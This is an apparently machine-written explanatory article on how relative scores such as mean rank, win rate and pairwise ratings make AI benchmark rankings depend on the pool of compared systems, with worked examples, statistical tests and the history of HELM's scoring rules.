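# Relative scoring in AI evaluations and how rankings change with the comparison pool

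## Absolute scores, relative scores and the comparison pool

Relative scoring grades an AI system by comparing it with the other systems in the same evaluation. Many public leaderboards rank language models this way, using each model's share of comparisons won, its average position across tests, or a rating like those used in chess. Under these scores, adding or removing one model can change the order of two others, even if their answers stay the same. Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect and, if it is, what to use instead.

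Almost every evaluation of this kind is based on a table with a row for each system and a column for each task. Each cell holds one result, such as the percentage of questions a model got right or the size of its forecasting error. For example, *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) analyses one table with 22 language models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and another with 4,507 models and 24 reasoning tasks. The systems in a table make up the comparison pool. Ranking them requires a single number for each row, and there are several ways to calculate it.

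### From a table to a ranking

- An average score is the mean of a system's own results across the tasks.
- An anchored score measures those results against a reference point that stays fixed when the pool changes, such as a human baseline or a named older model.
- A pool-normalised score rescales each result by the best, worst or average result in the current pool.
- A mean rank is the average of the positions (first, second, third and so on) that a system takes on the tasks.
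- A mean win rate is the share of comparisons a system wins, averaged over opponents and tasks.
- A rating fitted to pairwise votes is a strength that a statistical model infers from many contests between two systems, usually ones in which a person picks the better of two answers.

The average score is an absolute score because it depends only on one system's results. An anchored score also depends on an outside reference, but that reference is fixed, so adding or removing other systems doesn't change the score. Pool-normalised scores, mean ranks, mean win rates and fitted ratings are relative scores because their values depend on which other systems are in the table.

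*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. It distinguishes cardinal rules, which combine the numerical scores on each task, from ordinal rules, which use only the order of the models on each task. Average scores are cardinal, and so are pool-normalised ones, so a cardinal rule can still depend on the pool. Mean rank and mean win rate are ordinal.

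Suppose there are *n* systems and *m* tasks, and let $r_t(i)$ be the position of system *i* on task *t*, with 1 for the best. Then

$$\text{mean rank}(i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t(i)$$

$$\text{mean win rate}(i) = \frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\sum_{j \neq i} w_t(i,j)$$

where $w_t(i,j)$ is 1 if *i* beats *j* on task *t*, one half if they tie and 0 if *i* loses. A system's position on a task is just one plus the number of systems that finish ahead of it, so within a given pool the two measures always produce the same order. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, a benchmark for time-series forecasting, prove this. They also prove that the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system one strength and predicts wins from the differences, yields the same order again when all the systems have faced each other on the same tasks. Without ties, so does the Borda count, an eighteenth-century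 voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival below it on each ballot. An example that embarrasses mean rank therefore embarrasses all of them.

Evaluators use ranks instead of a plain average mostly because datasets can have different units. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) describes two datasets on which the typical squared error is about 0.1 and about 100. An average over the two is in effect a score on the second dataset alone, whereas ranks let both count equally. But ranks also count every step equally, however large the difference in error. In the fev-bench results, AutoETS, a classical statistical method, wins 33.0 per cent of its comparisons, and LightGBM, a machine-learning method, wins 31.8 per cent. The benchmark also reports an anchored score, the average reduction in error relative to a simple fixed forecast. On that score, AutoETS is 27 per cent worse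 than the simple forecast and LightGBM is 21 per cent better. AutoETS sometimes loses very badly, and a win rate counts those losses the same as narrow ones.

On the same benchmark, Shchur and colleagues checked how the pool affects each type of score by leaving out one model, Moirai-2.0. Toto-1.0's win rate rose from 72.4 to 73.2 per cent and TabPFN-TS's rose from 69.7 to 70.6, but their anchored scores did not change. None of the models in that comparison changed places, so relative scores can change without changing the ranking.

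Ratings are most useful when the results table has no numeric scores to average. Arena, a public leaderboard that rates models from people's votes between pairs of answers, listed Gemini 4 Argon at 1,537 points in late 2026, seven points ahead of the second model. Ratings of this type determine only the differences between systems, so 1,537 means nothing on its own. Whoever runs the leaderboard has to set the level by convention, for instance by giving a baseline model 1,000 points.

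### How two newcomers reverse an order

Suppose two systems, A and B, are compared on three tasks. A beats B on tasks 1 and 2 but loses to it on task 3. A leads with a mean rank of 1.33 (positions 1, 1 and 2), against 1.67 for B (positions 2, 2 and 1).

Now C and D join the comparison. The order is A, B, C, D on tasks 1 and 2, and B, C, D, A on task 3. B's positions are still 2, 2 and 1, but A's are now 1, 1 and 4, so A's mean rank worsens to 2.00. B now leads, even though A's and B's results have not changed and B beats C and D on every task. The table gives one set of scores that produces these orders.

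| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average score | Mean rank, A and B only | Mean rank, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 8 | 10.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.00 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.00 | – | 2.67 |
| D | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.50 | – | 3.67 |

Mean rank measures the distance between A and B in places, so every system that finishes between them on a task adds one place to the gap. On tasks 1 and 2 the newcomers, C and D, finish below both, and A stays one place ahead on each. On task 3 they finish between the two, and B's lead grows from one place to three. That is more than A's combined lead of two places on the other tasks, so B overtakes A. An entrant that beats both systems on every task, or loses to both on every task, cannot affect their order. The swap looks odder in win rates, because A stays at 67 per cent while B climbs from 33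 to 78 per cent by beating C and D.

The scores of A, B and C come from *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), which uses only those three systems. Adding C alone produces an exact tie between A and B, and the paper notes that more entrants like C would increase B's advantage. It treats A as clearly the better system, and A has the higher average score in both pools. That judgment depends on the scores, though. Someone who knew only the order of the systems on each task could reasonably take C and D as evidence about A, because A lost task 3 badly enough to fall behind two otherwise weak systems.

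C and D might well be weaker versions of B. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) shows that adding a weakened variant of a time series classifier to the comparison can significantly raise the original's rank.

There are also real cases among language models. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 models on the world history questions of MMLU by their average position on accuracy, speed and output length. Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. After the researchers added a Llama-2 model that was less accurate than all 15, Claude-3-Opus fell to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it landed between them on speed, just as C and D land between B and A.

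### Pool independence and Arrow's condition

A scoring rule has pool independence if the order of two systems stays the same when other systems enter or leave the pool. Average scores, anchored scores and pairwise majority have this property, but mean rank and mean win rate do not. Pairwise majority places A above B if A does better on more of the tasks. In the example, A beats B by two tasks to one regardless of which other systems are in the pool. Pairwise majority can also produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

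Writers on benchmarks often call this property "independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA), after a condition in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting. Strictly, Arrow's condition concerns changes in the ballots, with the set of candidates fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets it out by comparing two sets of ballots. If each voter puts x and y in the same order on their two ballots, the collective order of x and y must also be the same in both sets, even if the ballots differ in other ways.

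The four systems also show that mean rank can violate Arrow's condition, IIA, without any change in the pool. Suppose one version of task 3 gives the order B, C, D, A and another gives B, A, C, D. B beats A in both versions, so IIA requires the overall order of A and B to be the same. But mean rank puts B first with the first version (1.67 against 2.00) and A first with the second (1.33 against 1.67).

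The confusion is older than AI benchmarks. Blin (1976), in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives?*, traces it to Arrow, who illustrated his condition with a candidate who dies after the voting but before the count. The death changes the pool, and Blin objects that the condition does not concern "the absence or presence of certain alternatives". He allows that the two ideas are linked in one way, because the list of options can alter people's preferences. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant might choose steak over spaghetti, then notice lobster on the menu, conclude that the kitchen must be good, and switch to spaghetti. This doesn't happen in a multiple-choice exam, where a test-taker's marks are the same whoever else sits it.

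People who study benchmarks have a better reason for treating the two ideas as one. Under mean rank, a system that comes last on every task doesn't affect the distances between the systems above it, so moving C and D to the bottom has the same effect on A and B as deleting them. One example can therefore expose both failures. Benchmark results also tend to be kept while new models keep arriving, so it is usually the pool that changes. Zhang and Hardt accordingly state IIA for any two lists of models, which covers both ideas. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) reports how often new systems change a ranking under the heading of IIA. Gordienko and colleagues are more careful in *Beyond Arrow* and describe instability under a changing pool as a violation of the "benchmark analogue" of IIA.

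A ranking rule can satisfy Arrow's condition and still reorder existing systems when a new one is added, though only under contrived rules. For example, a leaderboard could rank by task 1 alone when the number of systems is even and by task 2 alone when it is odd. Arrow's condition holds because a single task determines the ranking in any given pool. But adding one system switches the task, which can reverse the whole ranking.

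### A changed pool, changed tasks and noise

Two models can swap places on a leaderboard because the tasks changed, even if the comparison pool did not, and using absolute scores does not prevent this. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) found that the choice of tasks greatly affects how methods perform relative to each other. The overall ranking can change even when the order on every task stays the same. Zhang and Hardt mix random labels into some tasks, which compresses the scores on them. If this shrank A's lead over B on tasks 1 and 2 from two points to half a point each, A would still win both tasks, but B would have the higher average. Their paper classes both such task changes and the addition of models as "irrelevant changes", but its results for cardinal and ordinal benchmarks concern different kinds of change.

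Selective reporting also changes the set of tasks, but for only one system. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* gives the example of a model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three datasets, for an average of 0.6. If its developer never submits the third result, the average rises to 0.9, and the model overtakes a rival that scored 0.8 on all three.

Scores also contain sampling noise, the variation that comes from having drawn these particular questions or votes and not others. More data reduces this noise but does not prevent the reversal between A and B, which C and D would cause even if every number in that table were exact. To estimate how much the results depend on which tasks were drawn, Shchur and colleagues resample the 100 tasks of fev-bench 1,000 times and recompute the results each time. The pool of models stays the same in every round, so an interval around a model's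 average win rate would not show how much a new entrant could change it. They publish intervals only for comparisons between two models, which a third model does not affect.

The pool's effect is easy to check when the full table of results is available. Deleting one model's row and recomputing the ranking shows whether any of the other models change order. The effect is harder to isolate on a live voting site, because a new model also brings new votes and users ask new questions in the meantime.

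### Where opinions divide

Practice has not settled on one answer. HELM, a widely used suite of language-model tests, began with mean win rate because its tests use different metrics. In 2025 its HELM Capabilities leaderboard used mean scores instead, partly because win rates depend on the pool, as Gordienko and colleagues recount in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, argue that a comparison between two algorithms should use only the results of those two. Another view is that relative scores are often the best available, because fixed multiple-choice tests miss open-ended uses. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), comparisons by users can capture those uses. Zhang and Hardt's work supports the view that every rule for combining results across tasks gives up something worth having.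 For decisions about safety, some hold that a system must meet a fixed threshold, however the other systems in the pool score.

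## The view that comparing two systems should involve only those two

Whether system A does better than system B on a set of tasks seems to depend only on A and B. If two research groups have the same results for both systems, they should reach the same conclusion about them, whatever else each group tested. Statisticians were already making this argument in the 1960s. Benavoli and colleagues applied it to machine learning in 2015, because the field's standard method for comparing two algorithms lets the other algorithms in the pool affect the result.

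### Judging a pair by mean rank

The method comes from Janez Demšar, a computer scientist in Ljubljana. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006), he reviewed five years of papers from a leading machine-learning conference and objected to authors who tested every pair of algorithms separately. Seven algorithms make 21 pairs, and some of those tests will come out significant by chance. He also distrusted averages, because scores on unrelated datasets may not be comparable and one excellent result can offset several poor ones.

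He recommended ranking the algorithms on each dataset and averaging each one's ranks. A Friedman test then checks whether the mean ranks differ by more than luck would explain if all the algorithms were equally good. If they do, a follow-up called the Nemenyi test looks for the pairs responsible. Two algorithms count as significantly different when their mean ranks are at least a "critical difference" apart:

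$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

Here *k* is the number of algorithms in the pool and *N* is the number of datasets. The constant *q* comes from a table and grows with the pool, from 1.96 for two algorithms to 3.16 for ten. This increase is meant to hold the chance of any false alarm across all the pairs to 5 per cent.

Demšar also introduced the critical difference diagram, which places the algorithms along a line by mean rank and uses a thick bar to join those whose mean ranks do not differ significantly. In his example, four versions of a decision-tree program had mean ranks between 1.96 and 3.14 over 14 datasets. The Friedman test showed a difference among the four, but the Nemenyi test showed none between any pair, because no two mean ranks were as far apart as the critical difference of 1.25.

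### How the rest of the pool gets in

Benavoli and colleagues write the test for a single pair as

$$z = \frac{|\bar{R}_A - \bar{R}_B|}{\sqrt{k(k+1)/6N}}$$

where $\bar{R}_A$ and $\bar{R}_B$ are the two mean ranks and a large *z* means a significant difference. Other systems affect both halves of the fraction. They change the mean ranks on top, and their number goes into *k* underneath.

To show the effect on the mean ranks, the paper constructs a case with 20 datasets and these accuracies:

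| System | Datasets 1–10 | Datasets 11–20 | Mean rank, A and B only | Mean rank, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 55 | 45 | – | 4.5 |
| D | 60 | 85 | – | 2.5 |
| E | 65 | 90 | – | 1.5 |

When A and B are compared on their own, each wins ten datasets and the p-value is 1. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two were really equal, and researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. When C, D and E are added, B's mean rank is 1.5 places better than A's. This exceeds the critical difference of about 1.4, so B now counts as significantly better. The gap arises because C, D and E all finish between B and A on the ten datasets that B wins, putting B four places ahead on each. On the ten that A wins, none of them finishes between the two, so A is only one place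 ahead.

Adding systems to the pool can hide a real difference between two of them even when the gap between their mean ranks stays the same, because the denominator of the test statistic grows. In a simulation, Benavoli and colleagues gave B a real advantage over A and added three systems that almost always beat both. The sign test, which only counts how many datasets each of the two wins, detected B's advantage 94 per cent of the time, while the mean-ranks test with all five systems detected it 4.6 per cent of the time. The term under the square root in the denominator is 1/*N* for two systems and 5/*N* for five, so the gap in mean rank has to be more than twice as large to be significant. With 20 datasets, B needs 15 wins to pass the sign test but all 20 to pass the mean-ranks test. The simulation did not correct for multiple comparisons, so such a correction does not explain the difference.

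The formula for the denominator assumes that every ordering of the systems is equally likely, as it would be if they were all equally good. But researchers run this test only after the Friedman test has suggested that the systems are not equally good. This seems to me the most damaging point against the method, since it concerns the derivation of the test and not just awkward examples.

The paper also tested seven ordinary classifiers on 54 datasets. Ten of the possible four-classifier pools contain both naive Bayes and a refinement called hidden naive Bayes. The mean-ranks test found a significant difference between these two in seven of the ten pools but not in the other three. A test that used only the pair's own results gave a p-value of 0.0002 every time. The mean-ranks result depended on the pool for only four of the 21 pairs of classifiers.

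Ali Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues report ranking reversals in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*. They compared methods for classifying time series, such as sensor readings, using published accuracies on 108 datasets. When they replaced ResNet with STSF in the pool, DrCIF overtook InceptionTime, and the difference between those two became significant. InceptionTime had ranked higher when the pool included ResNet, a weaker neural network, and DrCIF ranked higher when it included STSF, a weaker method of the same type as DrCIF.

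The same happened with weakened variants, which the researchers made by blending a method's accuracies with those of a poorer one. Replacing a weakened TS-CHIEF with a weakened DrCIF moved DrCIF ahead of TS-CHIEF. Benavoli and colleagues had already explained that a method's weaker variants tend to finish just behind it, so they come between it and a rival on the datasets it wins, but not on those it loses. A researcher who includes a few earlier versions of a new method for completeness can get this advantage without meaning to, and weak variants can enter AI leaderboards as well.

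### Tests and tables that use only the pair

Benavoli and colleagues recommend the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The Wilcoxon test takes the difference between A and B on each dataset, ranks these differences by size, and adds up the ranks separately for those that favour A and those that favour B. If the two totals are very unequal, the difference is significant. Demšar had recommended this test for studies of just two algorithms, and Benavoli and colleagues propose using it for every pair in larger studies too.

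The Wilcoxon test assumes that a larger gap on one dataset means more than a smaller gap on another, which is doubtful if the datasets use different units. The sign test avoids that assumption, but to find a significant difference it needs one system to win on a large majority of datasets, for instance 11 of 14.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues built the Multiple Comparison Matrix to replace the critical difference diagram. It is a grid with a cell for each pair, containing the mean difference in score, the count of wins, ties and losses, and the Wilcoxon p-value. This is the row for MultiROCKET, the most accurate of five methods in their example:

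| MultiROCKET against | Mean difference in accuracy | Wins / ties / losses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | 0.0119 | 63 / 10 / 35 | 0.0023 |
| H-InceptionTime | 0.0127 | 60 / 12 / 36 | 0.0149 |
| InceptionTime | 0.0160 | 65 / 9 / 34 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet | 0.0443 | 78 / 6 / 24 | 0.0001 or less |

Adding a sixth method would not change any of these numbers. The matrix also orders the methods by average accuracy instead of mean rank, so their order is stable too. Its designers advise reading the p-value as a description of how strongly two methods differ on this benchmark, not as a forecast for new datasets. Researchers often choose and tune their methods on the benchmark itself, which undermines such forecasts.

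### Correcting for many tests

The matrix reports uncorrected p-values, whereas Benavoli and colleagues recommend pairwise tests with a correction for the number of pairs. That correction depends on how many systems are in the pool, so adding or removing other systems can change whether the difference between two systems is statistically significant.

The usual choice is Holm's method. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that loosens at each step. With ten pairs, the smallest has to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on. Once a p-value misses its threshold, that pair and all the remaining ones count as not significant.

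The difference between MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime has a p-value of 0.0149. If ResNet is the only other method in the pool, there are three pairs. The two that involve ResNet have much smaller p-values and pass, so the threshold for the remaining pair is 0.05 and the difference is significant. If ROCKET and InceptionTime are also in the pool, there are ten pairs. MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime then have the seventh-smallest p-value, so their threshold is 0.0125 and the difference is not significant, although neither method has changed.

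To check how common this is, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues took four strong methods and added every possible set of four from a list of 19 others. Across the 3,876 resulting pools, the significant differences among the original four methods followed four different patterns, and the most frequent pattern appeared in fewer than half of the pools.

A simpler correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses that threshold for every pair. The *Manual* for Mirko Bunse's diagram-drawing software recommends it to anyone who doesn't want one pair's result to depend on another's. It removes that dependence, but the threshold still gets stricter as the pool grows. *Frequentist Model Comparison*, in the documentation of the model-comparison package evaluma, gives an example with 14 models. The strictest threshold is about 0.0038 if each model is compared only with a chosen baseline,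 and about 0.00055 if every pair is tested.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues prefer to control the risk of error for each pair rather than for the whole study. They point out that a full correction would have to count every variant the researchers tried and discarded, which nobody does. Corrections also make it possible to show that a new method is "not significantly worse" than the best one just by adding enough systems to the study.

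Demšar's worry still applies, though. The 24 methods in their collection make 276 pairs, and if all the methods were equally good, uncorrected tests would still give about 14 significant differences. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents an AI evaluation toolkit that favours pairwise comparisons and corrects them by default.

The pool here affects only whether a difference is labelled "significant", not the underlying p-value. Reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values is therefore a reasonable solution. *In-Context Time Series Classification with Random Convolutional Features* (2026) does this, and also gives the wins, draws, losses and mean difference for each pair.

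### When someone has to choose

Comparing every pair of systems may still not produce a ranking. The results can form a cycle, and many pairs have no clear winner. ROCKET and H-InceptionTime differ by 0.0008 in average accuracy, with 51 wins to 49 and a p-value of 0.75. *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026) compared six feature sets in pairs on 124 problems and found no significant difference in 85.3 per cent of the comparisons.

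*Ecological Cycle Optimizer* (2025), which introduces an optimisation algorithm, gives this indeterminacy as one reason for using mean ranks instead of pairwise tests. But a user who needs only one system doesn't always need a full ranking. MultiROCKET has more wins than losses against each of its four rivals, which is enough to choose it from this pool on accuracy. The choice is difficult when no system has such a record.

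The Multiple Comparison Matrix orders systems by average accuracy rather than by their pairwise results, so Demšar's objections to averages apply to that order.

Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, argue that excluding other systems from a comparison means giving something up. Ranks make datasets comparable by measuring each system against the others. Without them, evaluators need another way to weigh a lead on one dataset against a deficit on another. Counting wins is possible, but it treats all leads as equal. Jansen and colleagues instead require scores that are comparable across datasets, and place A above B only if A's expected value is at least as high under every way of valuing the scores that fits what is known about them. Other systems cannot affect that judgment, but the method deliberately leaves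 some pairs unranked.

Ignoring the other systems can also lose information. In an example from *Two Criteria for Performance Analysis of Optimization Algorithms* (2024), algorithm A finishes one place above B on 100 problems and one place below it on 400. Adding 97 other algorithms changes the comparison. According to the paper, this is because ranking only a few algorithms reduces every gap, large or small, to about one place. A sign test on A and B has the same weakness, since it would count 400 wins for B and 100 for A even if B won by tiny margins and A by enormous ones.

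### Uptake in 2025 and 2026

Time-series researchers have adopted part of the advice. The documentation for *plot_critical_difference*, a function in the time-series toolkit aeon, repeats Benavoli and colleagues' warning about the pool, and the function uses the Wilcoxon test with Holm's correction by default. The diagram still places systems by mean rank, so adding a system can change the order of the others. The toolkit also includes the Multiple Comparison Matrix (aeon, *plotting results*).

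*The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (2026), which presents a large collection of datasets, uses Wilcoxon tests and the matrix but also includes a critical difference diagram. *Random Feature Pruning for Multi-Class Classification* (2026) also relies on the diagram. *Adaptive Structured Pruning of Convolutional Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2026) uses the matrix, but its code comes from the group that hosts the matrix software, so it is weak evidence of wider adoption.

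The older Nemenyi test is easy to find elsewhere. *FedGPS* (2025), on training models across separate data holders, uses it and describes it as widely adopted. *PoolBench* (2026) applies it to all 171 pairs of 19 methods for extracting concepts from language models. The evaluma package also uses the Nemenyi test by default when comparing every model with every other. In the package's demonstration with four invented models, Model-A leads Model-B by about 20 points on average, yet the Nemenyi test gives a p-value of 0.11. On the same data, the Wilcoxon test with Model-B as the baseline gives a corrected p-value of 0.012.

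Some new proposals fix other problems but still depend on the pool. In *MARS*, Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026) call the Friedman test with follow-ups such as Nemenyi's the long-standing "gold standard" and object that it ignores the size of wins. They instead multiply each rank by a weight based on the best and worst scores in the pool. Adding a system that finishes last on every dataset can therefore reorder the others by lowering the worst score, whereas under plain mean ranks their order would not change.

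Many AI evaluations report no statistics, so the choice of statistical test does not yet matter for them. According to a figure Arawjo cites, only 16 per cent of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any.

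## The view that relative scores are often the best available

The Stanford researchers who chose mean win rate for HELM knew that it depended on the comparison pool. When Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) introduced a shorter version of the suite in *HELM Lite*, they warned that a mean win rate "cannot be interpreted in isolation". They used it anyway because they thought an average of the raw scores would be harder to defend. Most defenders of relative scoring likewise accept that a new entrant can reorder two older systems, but argue that absolute scores have faults that matter more in practice.

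### Scores in different units

HELM Lite combines several kinds of score. It uses the share of correct answers for multiple-choice exams and, for many short written answers, F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. For translation it uses BLEU, which counts short runs of words shared with a reference translation. All of these range from 0 to 1, but nobody can say how many exam questions a gain of 0.05 in BLEU is worth. Liang and colleagues call averaging such metrics "dubious semantically". A win rate avoids the problem because it depends only on which model did better on each test.

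An average also gives most weight to the tasks on which scores vary most. Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre that maintains HELM, published a leaderboard for long documents that averages scores on five tasks. On summarising novels, the 11 models scored between 0.110 and 0.176, so moving from last place to first adds 0.013 to a model's average. On one question-answering task, scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.70, so the same move adds 0.07. The table shows the top five models by average score, with their mean win rates calculated from the same results.

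| Model | Average score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 65% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 70% |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 72% |

GPT-4.1 leads either way, but GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick trade second and fifth place.

The win rates are not obviously the better guide here. Maverick beats GPT-4.1 mini on three of the five tasks, but one of those wins is 0.161 against 0.160 on summarisation, with only 100 examples per task. GPT-4.1 mini's two wins are by 0.04 and 0.09. If Maverick had scored 0.159 on summarisation, it would have shared second place with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Using ranks stops tasks with widely spread scores from dominating, but it also counts a lead that is probably noise as much as a large one.

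The win rates also depend on the pool. GPT-4.1 mini moves ahead of Palmyra X5, by 68.8 per cent to 67.5, without Meta's two models, Maverick and the weaker Llama 4 Scout.

Tasks differ in difficulty as well as in units, and the Rasch model, from educational testing, can account for difficulty without using ranks. It gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two. Stanford CRFM reports difficulties estimated from 183 models and more than 78,000 questions. If those difficulties are held fixed, a new model's ability depends only on its own answers, so it is an anchored score. But the method works only with answers marked right or wrong, so it doesn't solve the problem of combining an exam mark with a translation score.

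### How HELM changed its rule

The original 2022 version of HELM measured accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. An average across such different metrics would have been hard to interpret, and both this version and HELM Lite ranked models by mean win rate.

HELM Capabilities, which followed in March 2025, ranked 22 models by their mean score on five tests. Stanford CRFM said it dropped the mean win rate because that measure depends on the set of models being compared and is "sensitive to small variations in scenario scores that invert ranks".

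The new tests also made an average easier to justify. Four of the five produce some form of accuracy. The fifth, a dialogue test called WildBench, uses marks from 1 to 10, which the maintainers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Those endpoints are fixed, so the rescaled marks do not depend on the pool. The maintainers changed the tests and the rule together, and the argument about units was much weaker for the new tests, so HELM's history is weaker evidence against relative scores than it first appears.

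The first results still showed the problem that worries defenders of ranks, which is that a single test can have a large effect on the mean. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with a mean of 0.679, mainly because of a high score on one mathematics test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 0.674, although it was the best model on two of the five tests.

Later leaderboards from the same group, including the one for long documents and Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), also report mean scores. *MedHELM* (2025), a medical suite built on HELM's software, however, ranks models by their win rate across 35 benchmarks. DeepSeek R1 is first with 66 per cent, ahead of o3-mini with 64, but o3-mini has the higher average score, 0.77 against 0.75. The suite publishes both figures, so readers can see that first place depends on which one is used for ranking. MTEB, a benchmark for the numerical representations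 of text that search engines use, also uses a relative method, the Borda count.

HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, its leaderboards receive no new evaluations. New models can therefore no longer change the win rates on the older leaderboards, but only because those leaderboards leave them out.

### Open-ended answers and saturated tests

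Many of the tasks people give language models have no single correct answer. The quality of a letter or a travel plan has no natural unit, but most people can read two and say which they prefer. Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2025), in *ONEBENCH to Test Them All*, say that fixed test sets fall short for such open-ended abilities. Even *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which documents how developers game the voting site Chatbot Arena, acknowledges that such a site can in principle keep pace with the models because users can submit new questions every day.

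Evaluators can also grade open-ended answers one at a time. For WildBench, HELM Capabilities produces an absolute score by averaging the marks that three language models give each answer against a checklist. But a judge may favour models similar to itself, which is partly why Stanford CRFM used three. On the mathematics test, the maintainers replaced the original grading instructions after finding that these encouraged judges to hallucinate when an answer was long. It is also unclear what a mark of 7 out of 10 means, whereas a preference between two answers is easy to interpret.

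However, a preference doesn't show how much better the chosen answer was. Some users prefer short answers and others prefer thorough ones, so there may be no single quality for a rating to measure. Turning votes into a ranking also requires a statistical model, and some researchers hold that if the model is correct, the pool has no lasting effect on the order.

Saturation is another reason to prefer comparisons. Once the leading models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their absolute scores are too close together to be informative. A user can still ask two of those models a harder question and choose the better answer. Saturation by current models was one of the criteria Stanford CRFM considered when it picked the tests for HELM Capabilities.

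This argument supports using new questions more than it supports relative scores. Suppose one model answers 986 of 1,000 questions correctly and another answers 985. A win rate counts that one-question difference as a full win, but it can't add information the test didn't collect. A new fixed test can also separate the leaders. One task in HELM's long-document leaderboard requires models to retrieve the reply to one of several identical requests in a long conversation, and the best score on it was 0.256.

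### When the order is easier to predict than the scores

Some defenders make the broader claim that the order of systems on a benchmark is more trustworthy than their scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) provides evidence for this from eight benchmarks. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. Its results depend partly on its scaffold, the software that manages the model's tools, memory and retries.

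Testing agents is expensive. One run of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified costs a median of 163 dollars. To see whether part of a benchmark could stand in for all of it, Ndzomga chose a subset of tasks using some agents' results, then used the subset to predict how other agents would do on the full benchmark.

The predictions covered both the agents' order and their scores. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order is exactly right. R-squared measures how well the predicted scores match the actual ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing the average score for every agent.

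| Agents held out for the test | Rank correlation | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| One at a time, among agents with the same scaffold | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Each new agent in order of submission | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| All agents with a scaffold not seen before | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

These figures come from the method of choosing tasks that worked best on each benchmark. Averaged over all the methods Ndzomga tried, the rank correlations are between 0.85 and 0.91 and the R-squared values are between 0.46 and 0.74. The order is easier to predict than the scores, both with the best method and on average.

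The proposed explanation is that a new scaffold shifts or stretches every agent's score in roughly the same way. If two agents predicted to score 40 and 50 per cent score 55 and 65 instead, the predicted scores are wrong but the predicted order is right. Ndzomga applies the same reasoning to benchmarks in general. Their tasks are not a representative sample of real work, and their graders sometimes accept wrong answers. These faults distort scores, but they do not change the order if they affect every agent alike. On this view, ranking agents is more defensible than estimating their absolute capabilities.

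The study doesn't support mean win rates or other relative scores, though. It ranks agents by the share of tasks they complete, which is an absolute score, so adding a third agent could never reverse the order of two others on the full benchmark. The study varied the tasks and the agents held out for prediction, and stable prediction under those changes is a different property from a ranking that doesn't depend on the comparison pool.

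The comparison pool can still affect rankings through the choice of tasks. Ndzomga recommends testing new agents only on tasks with a past success rate of 30 to 70 per cent, because tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to show which agents are better. But success rates rise as stronger agents join the pool, and if the organisers then choose a new set of tasks, two older agents could change places on the shortened test. The recommended protocol limits this by keeping the tasks fixed until a run of the full benchmark shows that the short version has drifted.

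The last row of the table may also understate how well the scores did. R-squared compares the prediction errors with the spread of scores among the agents being tested. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a random fifth is only about three to eight agents. If those few happen to have similar scores, R-squared drops even when the errors are no larger. This may be part of why random splits gave the lowest figure, although they involve no deliberate change of scaffold. The predicted order was mostly right, but at worst about one pair of agents in ten came out in the wrong order, and on a close leaderboard those could easily be the pairs readers care about.

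### Training on the test

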